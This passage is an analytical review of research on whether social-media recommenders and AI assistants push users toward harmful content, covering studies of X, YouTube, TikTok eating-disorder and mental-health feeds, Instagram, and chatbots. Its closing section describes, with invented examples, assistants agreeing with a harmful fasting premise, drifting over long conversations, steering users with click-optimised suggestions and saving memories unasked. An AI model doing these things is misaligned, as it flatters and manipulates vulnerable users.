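| Values in posts people reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts people liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts people replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values reasonably well, but replies did not. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At the maximum weight, and with every other reaction counted as one like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total (0.068 × 27 = 1.84, against 0.93 for everything else). This is a rough illustration, since the ranking uses predicted reactions and gives other reactions their own weights.

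Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm responds to their replies by showing them more such posts. They say nobody has yet tested this explanation causally. The evidence about replies is also thin. The study has 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, the result is based on about 65 replies.

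The amplification estimates behind the −0.15 appear to come from a single analysis of all users. If so, the result shows that the values X tends to amplify, such as tradition and obedience to rules, are not the ones most participants rank highly. It doesn't show that X chooses posts that conflict with each person's own values. The team's replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04), so the mismatch is much better established for Democrats.

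The explanation has some support from inside the company. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that angry replies had been causing people to see more of the same content. His statement is probably better evidence for the cycle than 65 replies, although it is not a measurement. Bier also said the company had recently changed the system to favour posts from friends when it predicts replies, so the 2024 results may not describe X's present feed.

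Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, overstates the opposite case. It reports that people react more readily to posts they object to than to posts they agree with. The study found that most engagement was likes and reposts, which generally matched people's values. The mismatch between engagement and values appeared in a rare kind of reaction that the ranking may have weighted heavily.

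### Asking people about individual posts

General values are a fairly indirect measure of whether someone wants to see a particular post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked users more directly. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like each one.

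Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the time-ordered feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the time-ordered feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%.

Both differences in ratings are small, and the time-ordered feed had an advantage because users had chosen the accounts in it. Even so, the result counts against the idea that engagement measures satisfaction. Milli and colleagues point out that Twitter's algorithm greatly increases the time people spend on the platform, yet their participants barely preferred what it showed them.

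The team also tried ranking the roughly 20 tweets in each person's sample by what that person said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and hostile than the algorithm's. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that gave people what they asked for might therefore still show them plenty of hostile content. Stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of what people want, because some people will give the answer that sounds respectable.

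### Why engagement is neither a wish nor a push

Engagement depends partly on what the system shows and partly on how the person reacts:

number of reactions = items shown × chance of reacting to each one

Algorithmic push affects how many items a user is shown. Wanting to see an item can make a user more likely to react to it, but so can anger, worry or curiosity. A recommender that ranks by engagement estimates how likely the user is to react, and its estimate can be accurate without distinguishing between these reasons.

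Suppose the woman who likes workout videos has a sister who has begun a 21-day fast. YouTube suggests a video about these fasts, and she watches it to the end and comments to warn people against trying one. She wouldn't have searched for the video and doesn't want others like it. But her completed view and comment look much like an enthusiast's, so she may get more fasting videos the next day. Those videos would be an algorithmic push that began with her own behaviour, so neither her choice nor the algorithm alone would explain them.

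Young people interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* said that platforms treated their reactions as interest even when they had reacted out of concern or disagreement, or to support someone else. The interviews are evidence of how users experience their feeds, but they can't confirm what the algorithms did with those reactions.

A reply on X is more ambiguous evidence of what a user wanted than regular viewing on YouTube. Some people watch videos to be annoyed by them, but few would subscribe to a channel and spend an hour a week on it for that reason. Heavy viewing by a subscriber is therefore good evidence that she likes the channel now, but not that she liked such channels before YouTube first recommended one.

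What a person sees also depends on other people's engagement. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied this with a model and with experiments involving hundreds of participants. Each participant saw a ranked list of up to ten news articles, chose one to click on, and could also highlight it, much like pressing a "like" button. Each choice changed the ranking for later participants:

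gain in an article's popularity = 1 for a click, or 1 + η for a click and a highlight

The highest reward the team simulated was η = 100, which made one highlighted click count as much as 101 ordinary ones. People with more extreme views highlighted more often, which moved the articles they liked up the list. More moderate people then clicked on those articles more often, partly because people tend to click on whatever is near the top.

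When the ranking strongly rewarded highlights and used separate lists for left, centre and right, participants' clicks were more extreme and more polarised than under a neutral ranking. The experiment tested both features together, and only the simulations separate their effects. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking can lead many users to click on what a few are enthusiastic about, although people choosing from a short list of articles have far fewer ways to avoid that influence than people on a real platform.

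### How ranking may change what there is to choose

That experiment used a fixed set of articles, but on a real platform people can make more of whatever does well. If videos about ten-day fasts get more views than videos about skipping breakfast, creators have a reason to make more videos about ten-day fasts. Someone who later searches for diet advice will find more of these extreme videos, even if she never follows a recommendation.

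Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking could be harmful even where experiments find little change in viewers' opinions. Ranking rewards certain messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. The article is a commentary and relies on argument.

The argument does identify a real gap in the experiments. When researchers randomly assign people to different feeds, as they did on Facebook and later on X, both groups still see posts by people who have learned what the algorithm promotes. If ranking has made all those posts angrier, comparing the groups won't reveal it. A time-ordered feed therefore can't show what a platform would contain if it had never ranked posts by engagement.

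The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and says that audiences' feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. This is a hypothesis based on his own model of supply and demand, not a measurement.

In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand do have data on what creators made. They identified 34 channels that were unusually popular with the participants whose support for illegal or violent political action had risen, and compared them with 203 channels less popular with that group. Videos from the 34 channels contained about 40% more angry language.

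Of the 34 channels, 70% were news channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox, compared with 34% of the comparison group, which had more entertainment, such as *The Kelly Clarkson Show*. Much of the difference in anger may therefore be the difference between news and entertainment, so it doesn't show that angry channels radicalise their viewers.

Chandio and Nithyanand also used Granger causality to examine whether changes in production came before changes in viewing, or the reverse. This method tests whether adding the past values of one series improves predictions of another, compared with using only the second series' own past. For the group that became more extreme, production predicted viewing for three of the six kinds of language they measured. For anger, production and viewing each predicted the other, which they interpret as a possible feedback loop between creators and viewers. They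 acknowledge that the method can't establish causes, despite its name.

Their results warrant more scepticism than they express. Six of their 24 comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one if each comparison had used a single time lag, but they reported whichever lag gave the strongest result for each comparison, and the reported lags range from one to five days. If all five lags had been independent tests, chance would produce about five significant results. The lags overlap, so the number expected by chance is lower than five, but six is still weaker evidence than it first appears.

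It is also hard to see how 52 viewers could influence what CNN or Fox broadcast three days later. They might represent a much larger audience, or the channels and viewers might both have been reacting to the same events, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Without a record of YouTube's recommendations, even a convincing link between production and viewing wouldn't show that the recommender caused it.

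A platform could test the missing step by giving a randomly chosen group of creators extra visibility for their angrier posts and recording what they made next. But that would deliberately reward anger with attention. It would be better to give the extra visibility to calmer posts and record whether creators made more of them.

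## Do the YouTube findings hold for other harms, other platforms and younger users?

Most of the evidence so far concerns adults and political content, and much of the case for self-selection rests on YouTube subscriptions. That case applies only in part to content about eating disorders, self-harm and depression on TikTok and Instagram. Those platforms also show people more of whatever has held their attention, but pausing on a post for a few seconds can count as interest, and some users who pause are looking for help. Studies of both platforms have found that vulnerable users see much more potentially harmful content than others do. Nobody has yet shown how much of it they would have found without a recommender.

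### A feed that needs no subscriptions

Chen and colleagues could use subscriptions as a rough sign of what viewers wanted. TikTok gives researchers much less evidence of this, because its "For You" page starts playing videos as soon as someone opens the app, even if they follow no one. *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (iPhone in Canada, 2025) reports on a *Washington Post* study of more than 1,100 volunteers, which found that only about 10% of what they saw came from creators they followed.

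Exposure and consumption are also harder to separate on TikTok. YouTube suggests a video by showing its title and a still image, and the viewer has to click to watch it. On TikTok the suggestion is the video itself, which is already playing when she decides whether to swipe it away. The system uses the time she takes to decide as one of its signals. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) review the research in *TikTok and Eating Disorders* and conclude that recommendations may respond more to watch time than to likes.

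The kind of harm matters too, because a dieting video can do harm without changing anyone's opinions. The same review describes experiments in which young women felt worse about their bodies after watching pro-anorexia, dieting or appearance videos. Self-selection is also a weaker defence for the platform here. A woman with anorexia who searches for weight-loss videos has chosen them, but partly because of her illness, and showing them to her may make her more ill.

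### What people with eating disorders see

Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. Those with eating disorders received 335% more dieting videos, 146% more appearance videos and 142% more exercise videos, but were only slightly more likely to "like" the dieting videos.

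This mismatch does not prove algorithmic push, because people with eating disorders may have watched dieting videos for longer, which is a choice of sorts even if they never pressed anything. Likes on TikTok are a poor guide to this kind of choice, as replies were on X.

In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) linked the TikTok records of 42 people with eating disorders to a survey of their symptoms. These are probably the same 42 people, since 76% had anorexia in both studies. The paired design is like that of Chen and colleagues, but the sample is far smaller. People who received more videos with recovery hashtags also received more with pro-eating-disorder hashtags. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.91, and 0.81 after the researchers allowed for how many videos each person received overall.

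The team also examined 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags and judged that half contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as calorie counts or before-and-after pictures. Helpful videos are therefore often harmful too, so a recommender can expose users to harmful content without steering them away from recovery videos.

Neither kind of video was associated with worse symptoms, but with so few people the study could reliably detect only fairly strong associations. It also didn't examine which kind came first. In Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, adults with past or current eating disorders describe looking for recovery content and being drawn into videos about weight loss and beauty. Their accounts are plausible, but people can't know what their feeds would have contained if they had searched for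 something else.

### Thirty new accounts on TikTok

Automated accounts can make that comparison. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) did so for depression and loneliness. It ran 30 new TikTok accounts from 1 to 7 January 2026 and collected 8,727 videos. Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi had also worked on the counterfactual bots.

On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases that expressed distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely". The other half searched for help, with phrases such as "depression help". Each account watched 14 videos from its search results and then scrolled through 40 videos a day on the "For You" page. A language model judged whether each video concerned mental health, and the account responded according to one of three rules:

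- *Engaged* accounts watched mental-health videos for 25 seconds beyond a basic seven and skipped everything else after the basic seven.
- *Avoidant* accounts skipped mental-health videos after the basic seven seconds and watched everything else for longer.
- *Passive* accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds.

Five accounts followed each combination of search and rule. The table gives the average share of all the videos they saw, including those from the first day's searches.

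| Rule and first search | Mental-health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged, distress | 45.3% | 27.2% |
| Engaged, help | 45.4% | 17.8% |
| Passive, distress | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Passive, help | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Avoidant, distress | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Avoidant, help | 10.9% | 8.8% |

On the first day, sensitive content made up about 31–36% of videos for every group, although videos from the search results may account for much of that. The share fell sharply on the second day for the passive and avoidant accounts, but rose to about 42% by the end of the week for the engaged accounts.

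Accounts that searched for help and then engaged saw more supportive videos than harmful ones, but still saw seven or eight potentially harmful videos a day. Some of these were classed as suicide and self-harm content. The largest categories were milder: "toxic positivity", which dismisses real distress with cheerful slogans, and videos that encourage people to diagnose themselves.

Jamie and colleagues conclude that TikTok treats expressions of distress and requests for help in much the same way. The two engaged groups did see almost the same number of mental-health videos, but the content of those videos fits the conclusion less well. The accounts that had searched for help saw about a third fewer potentially harmful videos over the week, a sizeable difference to follow from two searches on the first day. With five accounts in each group, though, the true size of the difference is uncertain.

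### How much the labels can bear

Labelling errors weaken the finding that avoidance never clears the feed. A human annotator checked 100 videos and found that the language model had caught every genuine mental-health video, but that only 63% of the videos it flagged were genuine. That means it wrongly flagged at least seven of at most 88 unrelated videos. At that rate, a feed with no mental-health content would still appear to contain about 8%, so errors could account for most of the 11–13% that remained for avoidant accounts.

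The labels for potentially harmful videos were even less accurate. Jamie and colleagues report that nearly every session contained at least one such video within the first 40, but a modest rate of false alarms alone would produce that result. (Their appendix also gives a harmful share of about 42% for engaged accounts on the "For You" page alone. That conflicts with the table, because that page supplied about 40 of every 42 videos.) The main result still stands, because labelling errors of this size can't explain the gap between 45% and 12%.

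That result is evidence of a filter bubble that forms quickly. The accounts were new and differed only in their searches and their rules, so prior taste could not have produced the gap. A sock-puppet test can establish that TikTok will fill a feed with mental-health videos if an account lingers on them.

The study can't establish how many people linger, or on which videos. The engaged accounts watched every mental-health video for the same extra 25 seconds, whether it featured a therapist's advice or glorified self-harm. Someone who had searched for help would presumably watch the therapist for longer, and TikTok might then learn to separate the two kinds of video, but the study didn't test this. A fairer test of whether the system can recognise help-seeking would add accounts that linger only on supportive videos. The avoidant accounts were also unrealistic, since someone trying to escape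 mental-health videos would probably swipe away in less than seven seconds.

### What happens when real users skip

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025) carries a *Washington Post* analysis of the histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users, which gives a partial check on the sock puppets. For each mental-health video, the reporters counted how many others the user had received among the previous 50 videos and the next 50. They then averaged the change separately for videos that people had watched almost to the end and videos they had skipped:

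skips needed to undo one view = average rise after a full view ÷ average fall after a skip

On average, it took 2.2 skipped videos to cancel the effect of watching one about mental health, and 1.3 to cancel the effect of watching one about cats or politics. At those rates, someone who finishes one video in three on each topic and skips the other two would gradually get more videos about mental health and fewer about cats or politics.

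The calculation probably overstates the effect of a single view. Someone who finishes one video about anxiety may be in the mood to finish the next three, and those views also affect what TikTok shows her. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how its system works. Still, real users and sock puppets both got more mental-health videos after watching them and fewer after skipping them, and mental-health videos were harder to get rid of than videos on most other topics.

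Amy Russell's experience, described in the article, makes the results harder to classify as good or bad. TikTok's videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) led her to see a doctor, and she says the diagnosis changed her life for the better. Afterwards she couldn't get rid of the videos, which became stranger and less trustworthy. She genuinely wanted the videos at first and later genuinely wanted them gone, but a recommender that learns from months of viewing will be slow to adjust to that change.

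### Meta's study of teenagers

There is less evidence on adolescents, but Jamie and colleagues cite two relevant audits. In one, TikTok accounts registered to under-18s encountered harmful content about as often as adult accounts did, and in the other, minors sometimes encountered more of it. The most informative study of real teenagers was an internal one by Meta, which owns Instagram. Reuters made it public in October 2025 in *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens*.

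Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually sampled what those teenagers had seen on the platform over three months. A company can link survey answers to viewing data in this way without asking anybody to install a browser extension. The researchers used "eating disorder adjacent" for posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types or dealt with disordered eating.

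| | Often felt bad about their bodies (223) | Other teenagers (926) |
|---|---|---|
| "Eating disorder adjacent" posts | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All sensitive categories together | 27% | 13.6% |

The wider total includes posts about risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering. Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch rule violations, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content. The researchers weren't surprised, because most of the content was within the rules and Meta had only recently begun to build a tool to detect it.

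Reuters reports that the researchers couldn't establish the causal direction, since teenagers who felt bad about themselves might have been seeking out such posts. The survey's wording is another reason for caution. Chen and colleagues measured attitudes more than a year before they recorded any viewing, whereas Meta asked teenagers how they felt *after using Instagram*. If the posts make people feel bad, seeing many of them would put a teenager in the group that felt bad. A third factor, such as age or sex, might also affect both what teenagers see and how they feel.

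The design still improves on some of the company's earlier work because it at least includes records of what people saw. In its notes on a leaked presentation about Instagram and mental health, Facebook had said that the results reflected only respondents' perceptions and could not support causal claims.

Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who read the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and shows them more harmful content. She noted that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed, not from searches. That makes deliberate searching less likely to explain the whole gap, but a feed can also show teenagers more of the pictures they pause over, even if they never search for them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making its platforms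 safer.

Meta could run studies that outside researchers can't. It could identify which posts a teenager saw because she followed the account, which she searched for and which the system suggested. It could also test whether the suggested posts make teenagers feel worse. Randomly increasing those posts would be indefensible, but Meta could reduce them for a random half of the vulnerable group and ask the same questions a few months later.

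### New Instagram accounts and antisemitic posts

Three reports from 2026 describe new Instagram accounts that soon received antisemitic posts. Marks (2026), in *Algorithmic Escalation*, tested two accounts for the Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group. One followed mainstream wellness creators and the other mainstream fitness creators. Over three 45-minute sessions with each account, Marks recorded 59 videos from the first and 71 from the second, and classed 32.2% and 24% of them, respectively, as coded or explicit antisemitism.

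Those are percentages of the recorded videos, not of the feed. Fifty-nine videos in 135 minutes is about one every two and a quarter minutes, so the accounts almost certainly saw many more. The "coded" category is broad enough to include the claim that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. The accounts didn't like, follow or comment on anything that Marks had flagged, which makes this the best of the three tests of algorithmic push. But recording a link takes time, and Instagram may have treated that time as a sign of interest.

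For Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), researchers at an antisemitism research group searched for "synagogue" on a new account and watched a few of the videos that Instagram suggested. *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that nearly the whole feed was antisemitic after they had watched antisemitic videos for less than an hour. Dupré describes her own test in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*, published eight days later. She searched for neutral terms such as "rabbi" and tapped on some of the hateful posts among the results, without liking or following anything. Conspiracy theories about Jews reached her home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour.

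Meta replied that it doesn't tolerate antisemitism and is improving its detection of coded language. It also objected that creating an account specifically to engage with certain content doesn't represent "any genuine, legitimate use case".

Meta has a point that these accounts may not be typical. A new account has no history of other interests, so the first ones a user shows have more influence on its recommendations, and a journalist who was shown only harmless pictures of synagogues would have had nothing to report. But a curious teenager might easily search for "synagogue" and tap on something shocking. The reports show that Instagram can fill a feed with hateful content after a neutral search and a little curiosity, but they don't measure how many users this happens to.

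### One per cent of a very large number

Meta had also responded to the Nexus Project by saying that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had not changed since 2025. Prevalence is an average, so it can stay low even when many people see a great deal of harmful content.

The review of TikTok and eating disorders puts TikTok's active users at about 1.6 billion. Suppose that 1% of them have feeds with a lot of harmful content:

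people affected = 1,600,000,000 × 0.01 = 16,000,000

*Diet culture on TikTok* reports that about 14% of users are under 18. If so, the same rate would mean about 2.2 million minors. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the true rate for TikTok. It coincidentally matches Chen and colleagues' figure for rabbit-hole events that ended at an extremist channel, but one such event is not the same as a feed full of harmful videos.

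The average depends on how the harmful videos are spread. In each of these invented cases, 0.3% of everything that the 1.6 billion users see is harmful, provided that they all watch the same amount:

| Who sees the harmful videos | Share of those people's feeds | People for whom it exceeds a tenth of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.3% | 0 |
| One user in ten | 3% | 0 |
| One user in a hundred | 30% | 16 million |

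A platform could move from the first row to the last without changing the prevalence it reports. Prevalence also depends on what counts as a violation, and much of the content in the Meta study did not break any rules.

Real feeds show this kind of concentration. Among the 42 people with eating disorders, pro-eating-disorder videos made up 1.2% of the average feed but only 0.3% of the median one. One person's feed contained 20.2%, which accounts for about 40% of the group's average. In Meta's study, about 4.7% of what the average teenager saw was "eating disorder adjacent". Assuming all the teenagers saw the same number of posts, the fifth who often felt bad about their bodies saw about 43% of that material.

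Some of the people affected would have found the content anyway, so a large number of them doesn't show that the recommender is to blame. Suppose that 0.9% of users would have ended up with such feeds through their own searches and follows. Algorithmic push would then account for the remaining 0.1%, which is still 1.6 million people. A randomised experiment would need roughly 150,000 people in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing 1% from 0.9%. Meta or TikTok could run an experiment of that size, but it would be far larger than any that outside researchers have run with volunteers.

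## How does choosing what to ask an AI assistant differ from choosing what to watch?

People on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram choose among videos and posts that already exist. Someone using an AI assistant makes more of the choices herself. She picks the product, the topic, the wording and when to stop. But the system also does more, because it writes the content. If she asks for something harmful and gets it, her request partly explains the result, but the system could have declined.

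### Picking a video and writing a request

On YouTube, a woman looking for a workout can click on a recommended fasting video or ignore it, but she can't change what is in it. If she tells an assistant that she wants to lose five kilos before a wedding, it writes an answer to that request. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe traditional platforms as mediating between creators and consumers, and assistants as taking an active part in the conversation.

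Web search falls between the two:

| Who decides? | Feed | Web search | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and wording | Mostly the system | User | User |
| What to open | User, from a ranked list | User, from a ranked list | Usually no list, just one answer |
| Content | Creators | Authors of websites | System |
| When to stop | User, though the next video may start by itself | User | User, though the system may offer a next step |

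Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that a single answer hides the perspectives it leaves out, whereas a page of search results shows at least some of them. They also think that when a chatbot ends its answer by offering several next steps, users feel in control but are less likely to realise that they could dispute the answer. They draw on other people's research and don't test these claims directly. But it does seem harder to think of an alternative and ask for it than to click on one in a list.

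Self-selection seems to explain exposure to harmful content better for assistants than for feeds, since TikTok starts playing videos before anyone asks for anything, while an assistant mostly responds to requests. A typed request is also better evidence of what someone wants than a few seconds' pause on a video. People can also choose an assistant with weak safeguards because it is more likely to comply.

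After the first request, what users type and when they stop depend partly on the assistant's design. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary assistant with one designed to ask about the user's situation. People using the assistant that asked questions often replied with details, such as that a rash was painful and itchy. People using the ordinary assistant more often volunteered something new, changed the subject or ended the conversation early.

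### What people search for and what they open

A search engine's users write the request and other people write the results, so researchers can record the two separately. Ronald Robertson and colleagues did this in a 2023 *Nature* study of Google. *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023) reports that the study covered 102,114 search results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020. A browser extension logged the results each person saw and the links they followed. Using a paired design like that of Chen and colleagues, the researchers matched these records to survey answers in which people placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican.

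People's politics were only weakly and inconsistently related to how much partisan and unreliable news appeared in their Google search results, but more consistently related to which results they followed. In Scientific American's *People, Not Google's Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan 'Bubbles' Online*, Robertson says that Google generally doesn't personalise results much. The article mentions one possible exception, which is that people aged 65 and over saw slightly more right-leaning links, whatever their own politics.

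*'Strong' Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude* (Hendrix, 2022) reports figures from a preprint of the study. In 2018, unreliable sources made up 2.1% of the news people saw in search results and 3.6% of the news they engaged with. In 2020, the figures were 0.77% and 2.1%. The engagement figures appear to include sites people reached without searching, so the gap doesn't measure selective clicking alone.

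Search results depend on the user's wording as well as on the ranking. Robertson and colleagues' finding therefore suggests that neither wording nor ranking led Democrats and Republicans to see very different news on average. Wording may still affect what people learn.

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested the effect of wording in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They first asked people what they believed about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then what they would type into Google to learn about them. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the search terms leaned in one direction, for example by mentioning only health risks. The direction correlated weakly with people's prior beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were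 unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had meant to confirm what they already believed, so people can select one-sided information without meaning to.

Leung and Urminsky then assigned search terms at random. People who searched for "nuclear energy is good" ended up with a more favourable view of nuclear energy than people who searched for "nuclear energy is bad". The same happened on all six topics, with differences of 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a follow-up on caffeine, they showed everyone the same search results whatever their search term, and the difference disappeared. This is strong evidence that the search results changed people's minds, rather than the act of typing a slanted phrase.

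The effect of wording is probably much smaller when people choose their own search terms. In another study of caffeine, each extra point of prior belief went with 0.64 points of belief after the search, but only 0.045 of that (about 7%) came through the direction of the search term. Most people who kept their opinions would presumably have kept them whatever terms they used. The small effect also helps to explain how wording can matter in an experiment while Robertson and colleagues found so little difference between the parties' results.

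### The same question with a different answer

Leung and Urminsky also ran three tests with chatbots. In the first, 774 people read a ready-made answer from ChatGPT 3.5 to one of two opposing queries. Beliefs about petrol prices, crime rates and nuclear energy then differed between the two groups by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. (The article reports a difference of 0.1 standard deviations for caffeine and calls it highly significant, but both can't be right with a sample of this size, so the 0.1 is probably a misprint.) Participants could not ask follow-up questions.

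The second test is more useful for separating the user's part from the system's. The researchers had 793 people write their own question about how age affects mental abilities. A chatbot then answered it under a hidden instruction, assigned at random, either to give the most relevant and accurate answer or to give a balanced answer with several perspectives. People who got the balanced answer had a view of ageing about 0.4 standard deviations more positive afterward than those who got the other answer, and rated the answer no less useful or relevant.

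Both groups asked the same kinds of question, so the difference came from the system. What people ask therefore doesn't determine what they come to believe. We can't tell from this comparison which answer left people with more accurate beliefs, and each person asked only one question.

The third test used Microsoft's Bing, which then ran on GPT-4. A slanted query about caffeine again led to slanted beliefs. Bing sometimes replaced the user's wording with its own before searching, for instance by turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons".

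A chat window may also change what people ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research a controversial policy, such as universal health care, using either a conventional search page or one of two versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4. All the systems drew on the same balanced set of documents for each topic. On average, the share of a person's queries that favoured their existing view exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points with conventional search and by 15 to 16 points with the chatbots.

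People made only about three and a half queries each, so the gap is roughly half a query per person. The groups' attitudes changed by similar amounts, but chatbot users afterwards more strongly preferred an article that agreed with them over one that didn't. This is modest evidence from an old model, but it is a reason not to assume that users would have made every one-sided request elsewhere too.

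### What the YouTube measures become

Chen and colleagues' main measures have rough counterparts for an assistant:

| YouTube measure | Nearest counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown | Answer given | The user asked for it, and the answers she might have received instead don't appear in the record |
| Recommendation followed | Advice taken up | Most of what people do with advice happens outside the conversation |
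| Subscription | Saved memory or custom instructions | Users write custom instructions, but the system may create memories without being asked |
| Link from an outside page | Arrival from elsewhere, such as a question copied from a forum | Often none, because people open the assistant and type |
| Prior attitude | Prior belief, from an earlier survey | Close, but users may also state the belief in the request, and the system can respond to it |

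Chen and colleagues' list of alternative and extremist channels has no counterpart for AI assistants. An assistant writes each answer afresh, so someone has to judge the individual answers.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) has the closest equivalent to data on recommendations shown and followed. It uses the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, about 825,000 exchanges, to measure how often ChatGPT ended its replies with a question or suggestion and how often users followed it. ChatGPT made none in 57.1% of exchanges. Users followed the question or suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored it in 24.6%, so they followed about 43% of those they received.

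That figure does not measure influence, because the researchers' definition of steering includes requests for missing details. A user who asks about tax and then tells ChatGPT which country she lives in counts as steered. The researchers also used GPT-4o to label the exchanges, and its steering labels were right in 75% of the cases they checked.

Advice is harder to trace when people act on it outside the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts a regretted action only if the user connects it to something the AI said or did, for example by writing that she sent an email the AI had drafted and that the email backfired. This rule avoids blaming an assistant for what people had already decided, but it misses everyone who follows the advice and never comes back to say so.

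Saved memories are the weakest match, because a user has to click to subscribe to a YouTube channel, but ChatGPT can save a memory without being asked. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about some of the same users, and found no explicit request to save anything in 96% of cases. They identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "store". They may have missed some, since the examples they give are in English and most of the participants lived in Europe, but probably not enough to change the overall finding. Most of the memories (84%) accurately reflected what the user had said. A memory is therefore decent evidence of what someone told ChatGPT, but poor evidence that they wanted it to shape later answers.

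### How an assistant can push

An assistant can contribute to harm in at least five ways, shown here with invented examples:

- *Unrequested content*: she asks for a workout, and the answer also recommends a three-day fast.
- *Agreement with a harmful premise*: she writes that ten days without food will clean her liver, and the system plans the ten days without disputing the claim.
- *Suggested next questions*: under an answer about skipping breakfast, the app displays a button that asks how long a person can go without food.
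- *Drift over a long conversation*: after forty messages, the system helps with a plan that it would have questioned at the start.
- *Memory across sessions*: the system has saved a note that she is committed to fasting, and weeks later it takes the fast for granted when she asks why she is so tired.

Suggested questions come closest to a YouTube recommendation. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, describe a system that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company at the time, built for its assistant Cici. A language model reads the conversation and writes three questions the user might ask next. The goal of its training is:

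maximise the average chance that the user clicks on any of the three suggestions

Engineers trained the model that writes the suggestions on records of which ones people had clicked and which they had passed over, with additional rewards for variety, brevity and safety. In a week of live testing, the final version got 34% more clicks than the initial version. The model is in effect a recommender inside an assistant, except that it writes the items it recommends. The team also trained it to offer nothing in unsafe conversations, which it did correctly in 181 of 200 test cases (90.5%).

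Suggested questions can also depend on who the user is. In an example about intermittent fasting from *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025), the model receives the current question and answer, the earlier conversation, related searches, and a profile of a 35-year-old interested in fitness and healthy eating. When a user clicks a suggested question, it becomes the user's next message. Unless the company logs the click separately, a researcher reading the conversation will think the user wrote it.

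Karnam and colleagues found that suggestions of all kinds became more prominent after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. They attribute this mainly to the model, which is plausible, but their participants also began using ChatGPT for different things, such as role play and health questions.

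Drift in a conversation is harder to attribute to the user or the assistant alone, since the user's messages may change along with the answers. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of harmful behaviour in AI models, includes 229 real conversations that started innocently and first showed a problem between the second and fifth messages. It selected them for that pattern, so they show that it happens but not how often.

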